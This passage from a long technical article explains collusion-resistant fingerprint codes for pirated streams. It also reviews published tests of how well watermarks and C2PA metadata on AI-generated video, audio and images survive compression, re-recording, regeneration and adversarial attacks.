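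### Two subscribers who compare copies

Two accounts are enough for collusion, which means mixing differently marked copies to confuse the marks. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a random identifier. They receive the same version of about half the segments, and they can find the segments that differ by comparing their files. For each of those, they toss a coin to choose Alice's version or Bob's.

The resulting stream matches Alice's pattern in about 75% of segments, including all those where her pattern agrees with Bob's and half of the rest. It matches Bob's pattern equally well, and an uninvolved subscriber's pattern in about 50% of segments.

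With a 32-bit identifier, Alice matches in about 24 places. An innocent subscriber has about a 0.35% chance of matching in at least 24, so among a million subscribers roughly 3,500 look at least as guilty as Alice.

A longer random pattern solves this problem. Wherever Alice's and Bob's copies differ, the pirate stream has to match one of them, so however they combine their copies, at least one of them will match it in about 75% of segments. A pattern of about 230 bits is enough to trace one of them among a million subscribers, with at most a 1% chance of accusing anyone innocent and at most a 1% chance of missing both. At one bit per six-second segment, that takes 23 minutes of video.

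Three colluders can defeat the same pattern. They all hold the same version of a quarter of the segments, and in the rest they split two against one. If they always use the version that only one of them received in the split segments, each of them matches the stream in a quarter of the segments plus a third of the remaining three quarters, or 50%. Everyone else also matches 50%, so counting matches no longer identifies the colluders.

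### Tardos codes

In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos found a way round this that works for any number of colluders the designer plans for. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011) describe an improved version in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*. It relies on the marking assumption, that colluders who all received the same version of a segment must use it.

For each segment, the service secretly picks a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1. It then gives each viewer version B with probability p and version A otherwise. When a pirate copy turns up, the service scores every viewer on every segment:

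| Pirate copy contains | Viewer received B | Viewer received A |
|---|---|---|
| B | +√((1−p)/p) | −√(p/(1−p)) |
| A | −√((1−p)/p) | +√(p/(1−p)) |

If p = 0.1, one viewer in ten receives B. If the pirate copy contains B, those who received B gain 3 points and everyone else loses a third of a point. If the copy contains A, those who received A gain a third of a point and everyone else loses 3. Matching the pirate copy on a rare version is much stronger evidence than matching it on a common one. The service accuses anyone whose total passes a threshold.

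An innocent viewer's score averages zero, and after ℓ segments it typically lies within about √ℓ of zero. The colluders' combined score rises by an average of 2/π, or about 0.64, per segment, whatever they choose where their copies differ. The effect of those choices averages out over the service's secret probabilities, so the gain comes from the segments where they all hold the same version and must use it.

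If there are c colluders, each has an average score of 2ℓ/(πc), and at least one of them scores the average or more. For that person to stand out from the innocent viewers by t standard deviations, the service needs

2ℓ/(πc) = t·√ℓ

which gives ℓ = (π²/4)·t²·c². The length grows with the square of the number of colluders because each colluder's average score grows in proportion to the length, while the scatter in the innocent scores grows with its square root. Twice as many colluders halve each one's share of the evidence, and the service needs four times as many segments to make up for it. With n viewers and an acceptable chance ε of accusing anybody innocent, t² = 2·ln(n/ε) is a safe value. The formula becomes

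ℓ ≈ (π²/2)·c²·ln(n/ε)

Laarhoven and de Weger proved that a constant of π²/2, about 4.93, is enough for very large groups, and that 23.79 is enough for any group of two or more. Tardos's own proof used 100.

For a million viewers and a 1% chance of a false accusation, ln(n/ε) is 18.4, so tracing two colluders takes 23.79 × 4 × 18.4, or about 1,750 segments.

| Colluders | Segments | Six-second segments | Two-second segments |
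|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,750 | 2.9 hours | 58 minutes |
| 3 | 3,940 | 6.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 5 | 10,960 | 18 hours | 6 hours |
| 25 | 94,200 | 6.5 days | 2.2 days |

The first three rows are more conservative than a service needs, because the proof behind them also holds when the chance of missing every colluder is as low as one in 100 million. The last row uses a constant of 8.18, which Laarhoven and de Weger calculated for that group size and a 1% chance of missing every colluder.

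Codes can be much shorter if the designer assumes only two or three colluders, as the 230-bit pattern for Alice and Bob shows. *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates* (2010) lists several other codes for two pirates and an earlier one for three, which its designers tested only on a computer, against particular attacks. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues reached about a fifth of Tardos's original length by accepting a higher chance of missing pirates and assuming that the scores follow bell curves.

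The number of segments needed must still grow with the square of the number of colluders. Laarhoven and de Weger cite proofs that, for large groups, any code with two versions per segment must multiply that square by a constant of at least 2·ln 2, or about 1.39. With 25 colluders, that would mean around 16,000 segments, or nearly nine hours of video at two seconds per segment.

### Colluders in a live stream

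A 90-minute match is therefore too short to trace more than a few colluders. A service could keep counting segments across matches if it can link sessions to accounts and the same accounts keep colluding. At 900 segments a match, tracing three colluders would take between four and five matches, and tracing 25 would take about 105. This would expose a pirate business that relies on the same subscriptions all season, but not one that buys new accounts every week.

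Catching one colluder doesn't stop the others. When the service has only a finished recording, it can never be sure of finding the whole group, because the group can sacrifice a member by copying that person's stream exactly. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues, 2011) uses the live pirate's need to stay on air. The service reads the pirated stream as it goes out and cuts off each account whose score passes the threshold. The remaining members have to take over, and their scores keep rising until the service has caught them all. The service can generate the patterns in advance, which suits the fixed tokens of A/B marking, and it needs only slightly more segments than it would to catch one person.

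Laarhoven and colleagues start from a code of 109,585 segments for a million users and 25 colluding pirates, which allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of each kind of error. At six seconds per segment, that is about seven and a half days of video. *Dynamic Traitor Tracing Schemes, Revisited* (Laarhoven, 2013) presents a way to catch every colluder about twice as fast when the service does not know how they combine their copies. If it does know, the code length often grows only in proportion to the number of colluders.

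Pirates who sell many channels at once are easier to trace. Joudeh and Škorić (2022), in *Collusion-resistant fingerprinting of parallel content channels*, study colluders spread over several television channels, each person watching one channel at a time. A large group's best strategy is to divide evenly among the channels and pick one member's version at random for each segment. The information the broadcaster gains then grows with the square of the number of channels. If their conjecture about code length is right, ten colluders covering five channels are about as easy to trace as two on one channel. They note that most pirate boxes carry several channels, a case earlier theory had ignored.

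Re-recording helps the pirates because a camera or heavy compression can make some segments unreadable, and the marking assumption allows for no such damage. *The Blob*, a 2020 paper on protecting decryption software, quotes a correction from the earlier literature for codes with two versions, the kind that A/B marking uses. If the pirates can erase the mark in a share e of the segments where their copies agree, the code has to be 1/(1−e)² times as long. Erasing a fifth makes it about 1.6 times as long, and erasing half makes it four times as long.

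The calculation is irrelevant if pirates can delete the mark even where their copies agree, because no code helps then. A mark made with little effort can allow this. If the two versions differ only in frames that no other frame depends on, colluders can compare their copies, find those frames and drop or replace them. Giladi notes that this also works on recordings made from the HDMI output.

Customers of an AI video generator can seldom learn much about the mark by comparing their videos, because two requests usually produce two different videos. They could learn more if the provider let several people download the same video with a different customer number in each copy.

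### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The mathematics of collusion is proved and the method of delivery is public, but the evidence that the marks survive a pirate's camera is weaker. Giladi defines a session mark as one that remains after several rounds of camcording, filtering and recompression, but reports no test of this. Irdeto, Nagra and Synamedia offer documentation only under a non-disclosure agreement, according to their entries in DASH-IF's register of suppliers. DASH-IF stresses that a listing is not an approval.

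The suppliers' secrecy probably deters some pirates. A cryptographer told The Register that someone who breaks encryption knows it worked because the film plays, but someone who tries to remove a mark can never be sure. That uncertainty is a real risk for a pirate who uploads a film once.

In live sport, enforcement can show a pirate whether the broadcaster is still able to read the session mark. A pirate who loses an account a few minutes into a match learns that the mark was probably readable, and one whose altered stream stays up for the whole match has some reason to think it was not. The second conclusion is unreliable, because the broadcaster may not have found the stream or may have chosen to wait. Attacking a detector this way is slow, since each test takes several minutes and uses up an account, but a pirate business with many accounts could do it.

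Piracy Monitor's *Ultra HD Forum*, which presents guidance from an industry group for ultra-high-definition television, describes major broadcasters using marks as evidence to cut off an illegal live stream at its source. Other operators cancel subscriptions or block a family of compromised devices afterwards. To judge how well these measures work, outsiders would need to know how many pirate streams a broadcaster found, how many had a readable mark, and how long each stayed up after kick-off. A count of cancelled accounts would not be enough, because one pirate can use dozens.

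A correct reading can also lead to the wrong person, because the identifier belongs to an account, device or session that someone else may have been using. In a web-standards discussion in January 2014, Watson of Netflix gave the examples of stolen passwords and of devices that keep their identifier when sold. A service that cuts off a stream by mistake can restore the account the same evening. But a prosecutor would have to show who was using it, much as the Indian police had to find out who was sitting in the seat.

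## Measured robustness of marks on AI-generated video and audio

Companies that sell session marks publish little about how well they work. Marks for AI output are easier to study, because researchers can download several of the marking tools, mark a file and damage it however they like. Almost all the published results are about compression, editing or deliberate attacks on the file itself. Very few researchers have played marked speech aloud and recorded it again, and the main video benchmarks don't include filming a screen.

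### How current marks are made

Most marks for AI content follow the HiDDeN design, in which developers jointly train one network to embed the mark and another, the detector, to read it, while simulating damage to the marked content between the two steps.

Video Seal applies this method to video. To save computing time, it marks frames at a fixed interval and copies the pattern to their neighbours. The simulated damage used in training included video compression. Pixel Seal can mark both images and video. Its developers trained the embedder against a network that tries to spot marked pictures, instead of minimising the average difference between pixels. AudioSeal does a similar job for speech, with a mark that carries 16 bits. Its detector checks each sample of sound separately, so it can locate the marked part of a longer recording.

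Google's SynthID for images also marks the finished picture. A practical reason, given in *SynthID-Image*, is that the same marking system can then serve any generator.

VideoShield adds its mark during generation instead. A diffusion model builds a video from random noise, and VideoShield writes the message into the plus or minus signs of the noise values. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then reads the message from its signs. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) timed this at almost 11 seconds per video in *VideoMarkBench*, compared with 0.05 seconds for Video Seal. At those speeds, one machine would need about 345 years to check a billion videos for VideoShield's mark and about a year and a half for Video Seal's.

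Jiang and colleagues also report that VideoShield changes the video far more than the other marks do, judging by how similar each marked video is to an unmarked one. VideoShield changes the noise the model starts from, so the model makes a different video. The low similarity score therefore doesn't show that the marked video looks worse.

### Compression and other routine processing

Kazempourradi and colleagues published the most recent comparison in October 2026. For video, they tested Pixel Seal, Video Seal and a larger relative called ChunkySeal, at seven settings in total. They marked six 2.5-second clips and compressed them in eight ways with H.264 and H.265, the usual formats for online video, sometimes after shrinking or cropping the picture. A setting qualified only if the detector read at least 95% of the bits correctly in every clip after ordinary H.264 compression.

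Pixel Seal at twice its default strength had the best combined score for quality, robustness, speed and cost. Its detector read 99.9% of the bits after ordinary compression. Video Seal at the same strength also lost almost no bits but did slightly more visible damage. Neither mark qualified at its default strength, because each fell just short of 95% on one clip. Six clips are too few to tell which mark is better, and Kazempourradi and colleagues claim no significant difference between them.

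Both marks put 256 bits into 2.5 seconds of video, almost 900 times the data rate that DCI requires in cinemas. They can do this partly because the copy never leaves the computer, so the detector receives every frame in order and squarely aligned. A detector that already knows which message to expect can require only 167 of the 256 bits to match and still keep its false-positive rate below one in a million, so a copy can pass with about a third of its bits wrong.

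A provider that expects people to film the screen can't simply make the mark stronger. Increasing the strength of a plain spread-spectrum mark always gives a clearer signal. But Video Seal's detector read 100% of the bits at twice the default strength and only 95.4% at five and a half times the default, where the picture also looked much worse. Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest that compression damages such a strong pattern and that the detector wasn't trained on one.

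Another experiment put marked five-second clips through harsher changes, including rotation, mirroring and simulated screen recording. Video Seal passed the expected-message test on 92% of the copies. It failed on clips shrunk to half size and laid over another video.

Those tests used standard footage and animated films that the researchers marked afterwards. Jiang and colleagues instead marked 1,350 videos from three AI generators: Stable Video Diffusion, Sora and Hunyuan Video. They tested Video Seal, VideoShield, an older video mark called REVMark, and StegaStamp, the image mark built for cameras, which they applied to every frame. The detectors made almost no errors on undamaged videos. The researchers also tried ordinary processing, including blur, noise, cropping, compression and dropped frames, and some of it removed marks.

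Most of their detection thresholds allow a false-positive rate of up to 0.01%. A platform that ran such a detector on a billion unmarked videos could get up to 100,000 false alarms.

*SynthID-Image* reports a test of SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners. The engineers asked people to look for visible flaws and measured how often the detector missed a mark after various changes to the picture. SynthID-O did better on both measures than the published marks they compared it with. They set every detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, at which a billion unmarked pictures would produce a million false alarms. The main figure is an average over many kinds of change, so a mark could score well and still fail badly on one of them.

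### Routine processing of audio

Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested seven audio configurations on 46 clips, 40 of them speech. They processed the clips with MP3 and AAC compression, changes of sampling rate, a drop in volume and faint noise. AudioSeal had the best combined score, and its detector read 99.7% of the bits after MP3 compression. WavMark was more robust and lost no bits in the same test, but it scored lower overall because it reduced speech quality more and needed almost seven times as much computing.

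The streaming version of AudioSeal would be a poor choice for detecting fake phone calls. It puts most of its mark between 4,000 and 6,000 cycles a second, and telephone-quality sound contains nothing above about 4,000. Once the sound had been reduced to telephone quality, its detector did no better than guessing. The base version, which puts its mark below about 2,000 cycles a second, kept 99.9% of its bits.

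In another experiment, Kazempourradi and colleagues tested much harder alterations, including heavy noise, changes of pitch and speed, short excerpts and simulated re-recording. The base version of AudioSeal recovered its full 16-bit message from only 24% of the copies. A mark can therefore look nearly perfect or fairly weak depending on the damage a benchmark includes.

### False positives in the same tests

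TrustMark's false alarms on unmarked images, described earlier, came from its detectors' error correction, which turns a slightly damaged message into the nearest valid one. The random bits a detector reads from an unmarked image are sometimes close enough to a valid message by chance that it reports a watermark. When Kazempourradi and colleagues required 74 of the 100 transmitted bits to match one expected message, none of the 85 unmarked images passed.

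This remedy is harder to apply to AudioSeal because its message is only 16 bits long. Random bits match a given message about once in 65,000 times, so no rule based on the message alone can reach a false-match rate of one in a million. A verifier has to rely on the detector's separate score for whether a mark is present. That score produced no false alarms on the 46 unmarked clips, but this result only rules out a rate above 7.7%. Showing a rate below one in a thousand would take 3,688 clips without an error, and one in a million would take about 3.7 million.

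The detector's output can also depend on the computer that runs it. The researchers decoded the same 13 files on a Linux server and on an Apple laptop. In two video files, one or two of the 256 bits came out differently because the machines converted colours in slightly different ways. A difference this small would rarely change a verdict, but it could matter to a verifier that requires an exact match.

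### Speech played through a loudspeaker

An earlier benchmark, AudioMarkBench, tested three audio marks against 15 kinds of damage, using only speech. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) reproduced nine marks for *SoK*, a systematic review of audio watermarking. Five were based on neural networks and four on hand-designed patterns, and the team tested them against 22 kinds of attack on speech and singing. They also played the marked sound through a loudspeaker and recorded it, which hardly anybody else has done with recent marks.

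The researchers made five samples with each of the nine marks, played them through a MacBook Pro's speakers and recorded them with a MacBook Pro's microphone from 0.5, 2.5 and 5 metres away. At 0.5 metres they also tried a USB microphone and a pair of desktop speakers. None of the developers had claimed that their mark would survive this kind of re-recording.

The table below combines the results with those from a simulation in which Wen and colleagues used software to add a room's echoes to the marked file.

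| Mark | Simulated room | 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | Read | Read | Read | Lost |
| WavMark | Read | Read | Lost | Lost |
| Patchwork | Lost | Read | Lost | Lost |
| audiowmark | Read | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| AudioSeal, SilentCipher, RobustDNN, FSVC, Norm-space | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

When one laptop recorded another across a desk, Timbre, a 10-bit mark designed to expose cloned voices, did best. AudioSeal had the best overall score in the compression tests but lost its message even at half a metre, so those tests alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a mark for AI speech that might be re-recorded.

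At the shortest distance, the simulation matched the real-room result for seven of the nine marks. The exceptions were audiowmark, which survived only the simulated room, and Patchwork, which survived only the real one. Patchwork's success at half a metre may have been marginal, because Wen and colleagues' discussion doesn't quite match their summary table and names only WavMark and Timbre as exceptions to the general loss of accuracy.

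Five samples per mark, at 16 bits each, give only 80 bits, and pure guessing would get between about 39% and 61% of those right 19 times out of 20. A reported accuracy of 40% or 60% is therefore no evidence that any of the message survived. The test also can't rule out occasional success, because a mark that survived two replays in five would still fail all five trials about 8% of the time.

The reported accuracies also measure how well the message is recovered, while a platform may only need to know whether a mark is present. AudioSeal checks for a mark separately from reading its message, so it might still detect one whose message it can't read. That would matter a good deal for provenance, because a platform doesn't need a customer number to label something as AI-generated.

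Changing the microphone or the speakers made little difference, but Wen and colleagues warn against relying on this result because most of the marks had already failed with the original equipment.

The failures may be due more to how developers trained these marks than to limits on what a mark can do. The mark that Tai and Mansour designed for rooms survived simulated ones, although it carried no message. Wen and colleagues also describe DeAR, a neural mark whose developers simulated room acoustics during training to prepare it for re-recording, but it was not among the nine they tested. AudioSeal's training included an echo, but that evidently was not enough. *SoK* (2024), another survey of marks on AI content, had already listed recaptured audio as a critical open problem.

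The marks were also vulnerable to some simple edits. Changing the pitch defeated all nine with little loss of sound quality, and changing the speed defeated most. Timbre, WavMark and Patchwork withstood speed changes better, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the way these marks repeat their pattern. An investigator with the original soundtrack could undo such a change before looking for the mark, but someone checking a suspicious voice message has no original.

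### Video filmed off a screen

No one seems to have published a test that involved playing a marked AI-generated video on a screen, filming it with a phone and trying to read the mark. Jiang and colleagues' tests included eight kinds of routine processing, none of which involves a camera. Kazempourradi and colleagues simulated screen recording in software. In a few of those cases, a fingerprint still identified the clip after the Video Seal watermark had failed.

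Good results on compression don't show that a mark will survive being filmed, because compression mostly leaves the pattern in place, while a camera misaligns it. A detector that can't realign the pattern can only guess, even if it can tolerate losing a third of the bits.

The evidence is mixed even for cropping, which happens when a camera is badly aimed. Video Seal's detector worked on cropped video clips, but it did no better than guessing on still images cropped to half their width and height. Pixel Seal got 83% of the bits right on those images. WAM, the most robust image mark in that test, makes a separate prediction for every pixel and got 96% right.

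Researchers have done much more work on photographs of screens. *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026) lists about ten image marks designed to survive being photographed this way. PIMoG's designers, for example, trained it on simulated perspective, uneven light and moiré, the wavy bands that appear when a camera's pixel grid doesn't line up with the screen's. More recent designs try to recover a mark from a photograph of only part of the screen. According to the paper, all of them ignore collusion, in which somebody combines photographs of several screens showing differently marked copies.

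*TIACam* (2026) compares how well marks from StegaStamp, PIMoG, HiDDeN and its own method could be read after images were displayed on several monitors and photographed with several phones. It also tested photographs of printed copies. The video benchmarks include no proper re-recording tests like these, although *TIACam* shows that they aren't hard to do. However, it tested only still images and marks designed for them.

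The results may not transfer directly to video. A phone filming a video gives each frame a shorter exposure than a careful photograph gets, then compresses the footage heavily. But a detector can add up evidence from many frames, as cinema detectors do, and an eight-second clip at 24 frames a second has 192. Only a test could show which effect is larger for Pixel Seal or Video Seal.

Designers of these marks acknowledge that software imitates a camera imperfectly. In *Sim-to-Real*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue that formulas for the effects of filming a screen leave out some kinds of damage and treat the others as independent. They had a reason to stress these faults because they were proposing a replacement, but their criticism agrees with the audio results, where the simulated room misjudged two of nine marks.

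A mark that survives a camera may also be more visible. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) state in *NiMark* that resisting photographs of a screen typically takes a strong mark, which inevitably degrades the image. Their method instead leaves the image unchanged and computes a key that links it to its owner, so it is closer to fingerprinting than to watermarking. An AI company that competes on picture quality has a reason to prefer a weaker mark. Most benchmarks favor weaker marks too, because they measure visible damage but not whether a mark survives capture by a camera.

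### Rebuilding the content with another model

In theory, faint marks should not survive regeneration by another model, and the tests on speech agree.

Wen and colleagues tried five voice-conversion models, which take a recording and produce the same words in a chosen voice, on seven marks. Every detector they tested got only about half of the bits right, no better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the models can attack marked speech without much loss of quality, but their figures are less favourable. On a standard measure of speech quality, marked speech scored 4.17 before the attack and between 1.07 and 2.33 afterwards, depending on the model. On another measure, the best model's score fell only from 4.87 to 4.04. They counted a score as fairly good if it stayed above half of the original. A listener in a quiet room might well notice the difference, but somebody who receives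 a fraudulent phone call probably wouldn't, because the line already degrades the sound.

Wen and colleagues trained text-to-speech models on marked recordings of a voice, as someone cloning it might do. Surprisingly, the cloned speech carried Timbre's message with about 100% accuracy, even though these models generate new speech from written text. The other marks disappeared. The models had evidently learned Timbre's mark as if it were part of the voice. A public figure could use this to make clones traceable, but only if the person who made the clone trained a model on marked recordings. Timbre's mark was also lost when the attacker only gave an existing model a short sample to imitate.

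People may most often rebuild pictures without intending to attack the mark. Many now turn a still image into a short video with an AI model, which generates every frame from scratch. In *WaTeRFlow*, Jeong, In and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mark in the still image could be read from the resulting video. For two marks designed to survive AI editing, the detector read 99.99% of the bits correctly in the still image. In the video, the average fell to 63% for Robust-Wide and 74% for VINE.

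Both marks carry 100 bits, so they need the 74 matches that Kazempourradi and colleagues calculated for a one-in-a-million error rate. VINE's average is almost exactly 74, so many single frames would fall short, and Robust-Wide's average is well below it. Jeong and colleagues trained their own mark with a video generator in the loop and reached 85% on average and 97% in the first frame. Their test involves no camera, but it shows that training against a particular kind of damage can recover much of the loss.

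### Attackers who have the detector

In some attacks, the attacker makes small changes to the file that people hardly notice but that mislead the detector. How well this works depends mainly on what the attacker knows about the detector.

If the attacker has the detector itself, the video marks tested this way offer no real protection. Three of the four marks that Jiang and colleagues studied failed, and they did not attack the fourth, VideoShield, in this case because doing so takes too much memory. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) summarises the outcome as complete failure even when the changes were small. Detectors missed all the marked videos and reported marks in all the unmarked ones.

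The results were less one-sided when the attacker could only submit videos to the detector and see its answers. The attacker could still remove marks with enough queries, but adding a false mark to an unmarked video was much harder. This fits what happened with copy-control marks, where the attackers' main advantage was access to a working detector.

Researchers know most about Pixel Seal, Video Seal, AudioSeal and WavMark because anyone can download them. Attackers can therefore get the whole detector for any of these marks, unless a provider retrains it and keeps the new version private. SynthID's detector is not public, which protects it better but prevents outsiders from measuring how well it works.

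*SynthID-Image* contains the fullest reply from a developer. Its engineers accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive. They mention limiting how many queries a user can send to the detector and giving outside customers only the software that adds the mark. They also argue that many published evaluations mislead people about how effective watermarks are, because they cover too few kinds of change or choose them arbitrarily. That is a fair criticism of several benchmarks, though the company's decision to keep its detector private makes it hard for others to produce better ones.

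Wen and colleagues point out that a company can repair a flaw in its detector but can't change the marks in files that people have already downloaded. A new attack therefore works on every old file for as long as copies exist, and limits on queries don't solve this problem. Studios face the same problem with old films, but a cinema mark is most useful in the first weeks after release, while a fake video can resurface years later.

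How a detector combines evidence from many frames also affects how easily someone can mislead it. Jiang and colleagues compared seven methods of combining it and found that medians held up better than averages, as Venkatesan and Jakubowski had argued for spread-spectrum marks.

### False marks on genuine footage

Jiang and colleagues' results mean that discrediting a real video with a forged mark is easy for someone who has the detector and fairly hard for anyone else. They tested real YouTube clips, so the experiment closely matches the case that worries journalists.

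Visible marks are easier to fake, because anybody can see what to copy. Some video generators, including OpenAI's Sora 2, put a logo on their output. Wang and colleagues tested how such logos affect software that judges from a video's appearance whether an AI system made it. The software isn't designed to look for watermarks. The researchers collected 3,000 real videos and 3,500 from five generators. They tested ten programs, most of which they had trained or adapted on real videos and on AI videos with their original logos.

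Erasing the logos from the AI videos made every program recognise fewer of them, with drops of 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Pasting Sora 2's logo onto real videos made nine of the ten programs call more of those videos fake. The most accurate program, for example, correctly cleared 86% of real videos without the logo but only 78% with it. The programs had partly learned to recognise the logo instead of flaws in the video.

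Erasing a logo leaves traces that could themselves have lowered accuracy, so Wang and colleagues also tried erasing an equally large patch of picture that contained no logo. Accuracy then fell by two points at most. Erasing the logo lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points on Sora 2 videos, compared with 3 to 6 points for two other generators, so detectors seem to rely more on a logo when it is more prominent. Including altered videos in the training recovered three or four points.

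Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest using fingerprints alongside marks. Fingerprints have their own forgery problem, but the combination helps with ordinary damage. The mark or the fingerprint identified 69% of damaged image copies, compared with 62% for the mark alone. For audio, the combination identified 71%, compared with 24% for the mark alone. Fingerprints may be especially useful for replayed sound. In simulated re-recordings, one open program found the right track 85% of the time and another 45%.

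But an attacker can alter an unrelated picture so that its fingerprint matches a registered one. This worked in 87% of attempts against the fingerprint that recognised the most damaged images, with changes of at most 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. It almost never worked against PDQ, a simpler fingerprint that recognises fewer damaged copies. Kazempourradi and colleagues say the first fingerprint is robust because its score changes smoothly as the picture changes, and that this also lets an attacker see which changes bring the picture closer to a match. They recommend treating any match, from a mark or a fingerprint, as a pointer to a record that somebody still has to confirm.

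## How AI marking is deployed and regulated

Most laboratory tests cover marks that anyone can download. SynthID is probably the most common mark in everyday use. Google introduced it for AI images in August 2023 and keeps its detector on its own servers. Google's total rose from 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio in May 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*) to more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio in October (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). Over that period, Google marked an average of about 570 million images and videos a day.

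People ask Google to check a file about a million times a day, or roughly once for every 570 files it marks. That count covers Search, the Gemini app and the Chrome browser, but not any checks that platforms may run themselves. *SynthID-Image* predicts that most checks will eventually be automatic, with detectors scanning most of what people share online.

### Who can read SynthID

Google uses SynthID to mark the output of Gemini and of its image (Imagen), video (Veo) and music (Lyria) generators. OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao also use SynthID, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as joining soon. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* also names ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, but in October the front page of Google's detector listed only Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

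Google let journalists and researchers try an early version of its detector from May 2025, and in October 2026 it opened the detector to anyone who signs in. The user uploads an image, video or audio file, and the site reports whether it found a mark. For video and audio, it also shows which segments are marked.

A positive result can be correct and still mislead people. Google's sample result reads that the file "was made or edited with Google AI", so a real photograph retouched with Gemini gets the same result as a fully generated image, and people could easily take it as proof that the photograph is fake. A negative result may mean that the file came from another company's model or that heavy editing weakened the mark.

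Rijo found no error rates in the site's documentation. The nearest figure is a 99.72% detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, from Google's own test of the version it offers to partners. According to the site, it reports a mark in an unmarked file in very rare cases. If half of the million daily checks involve unmarked files, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 500 false alarms a day, while a rate of one in a million would produce one every two days.

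*SynthID-Image* describes a way to set the threshold without assuming that an unmarked picture yields random bits. The engineers run the detector on n unmarked images and record the scores. For a new image, they count how many of those scores are at least as high, call that number m, and calculate

p = (1 + m)/(n + 1)

The detector reports a mark only if the p-value is at or below the chosen false-positive rate. With 9,999 unmarked images, the p-value can't be lower than one in 10,000, so a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 unmarked images. A matching set of marked images limits false negatives, and the detector can decline to answer when neither result is clear. The public site instead reports doubtful cases as "not detected".

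The site limits daily use, and its terms ban bulk checking by software. These limits slow attackers who want to learn about the mark by querying the detector, as owners of copy-control devices could do with theirs. They also stop outsiders from measuring the error rate, which would take millions of unmarked files. Google is letting selected partners, including Snap, Shutterstock and Canva, try an interface for checking files from their own software, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026).

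### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI combines several kinds of mark. According to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began attaching C2PA's signed metadata to images in 2024 and later extended it to Sora videos. It has also used visible marks in Sora and a hidden audio mark in Voice Engine, its voice generator. It added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and in October it started marking text in the European Union.

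That account does not mention SynthID for video, and OpenAI's public checker lists images, audio files and PDFs as supported types. If Sora videos carry no other hidden mark, a copy filmed off a screen loses the metadata and keeps only the logo, which is easy to crop out or erase. The checker gives no verdict when it finds no signal. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* warns that the tool can miss the company's own content if the signal is missing or degraded.

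Meta runs a separate checker for pictures from its Muse Image models. Constantin reports that Reuters found in July 2026 that the checker missed some of Meta's own AI-generated pictures after they were cropped. Photographing a screen can crop a picture and usually does worse damage too, so the checker will probably struggle with re-recorded pictures.

### How C2PA works, and how files lose their records

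Metadata can hold much more information than a watermark, and C2PA's version also shows who vouches for it. The process has four steps:

1. The generator writes a manifest, a record that can include which program made the file and what edits followed.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds it to the manifest. C2PA calls this link the hard binding.
3. The company signs the manifest with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies it.
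4. Anyone who receives the file can use software to check the signature, the certificate's issuer and the hash.

These checks expose tampering, but a copy can easily lose the manifest. A screenshot or a video filmed off a screen is a new file with no manifest. Recompressing a video removes the manifest or breaks the hash.

A company can make lost manifests recoverable by keeping copies in an online repository and linking each one to its content through a soft binding, which is either a watermark that carries a lookup key or a fingerprint that the repository can match. Software that receives a file without a manifest reads the watermark or calculates the fingerprint and uses it to retrieve the manifest from the repository. In September 2026, C2PA's list of soft-binding methods contained 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. A platform that wanted to recover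 every manifest would have to support dozens of methods.

A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than an attached one. Its hash was computed from the original file and can't match a re-recorded copy, so the signature proves only that the company vouched for the original. The watermark or fingerprint is the only link between that original and the copy. C2PA therefore forbids using a watermark or fingerprint (a "soft binding") in place of a hash (a "hard binding").

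Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the two kinds of soft binding, watermarks and fingerprints, can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed the ISCC fingerprint, an open standard on C2PA's list, so much that 62% of images no longer matched their unmarked versions. A provider that uses both should therefore calculate the fingerprint after adding the watermark. The researchers also warn that fingerprints can threaten privacy, because attackers have reconstructed recognisable pictures from some types, and anyone who reads a manifest can see the fingerprint in it.

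### What video generators actually attach

*Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), a study by TokenRhythm Technologies, examined the metadata that 19 commercial video models attach to their output, using 605 clips bought through an intermediary. Eight models attached C2PA manifests, ten attached metadata in a format set by a Chinese national standard, and one attached nothing. The researchers did not look for hidden watermarks, and they left out Google's Veo because it rejected their requests.

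| Models | Metadata | What the researchers could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 (ByteDance's BytePlus) | C2PA | Signer and exact model in all 187 audited clips |
| FLUX.3 | C2PA | Signer and model, in one clip |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | C2PA | Nothing, because the one clip failed validation |
| Grok Imagine (two versions) | C2PA | That the file was unaltered, but not who signed it |
| Wan, HappyHorse, Kling and Hailuo | Chinese standard | Only that the format was correct |
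| Seedance 1.5 Pro (ByteDance) | None | Nothing, in any of 61 clips |

Grok's manifests had valid signatures, but these were almost worthless as proof of origin. Each of the 142 clips had its own certificate, which no outside authority had issued, so anyone could make an equally valid signature under the same product name. Even the Seedance result depended on the researchers' decision to trust the issuer of BytePlus's certificate, an issuer that is not on C2PA's trust list.

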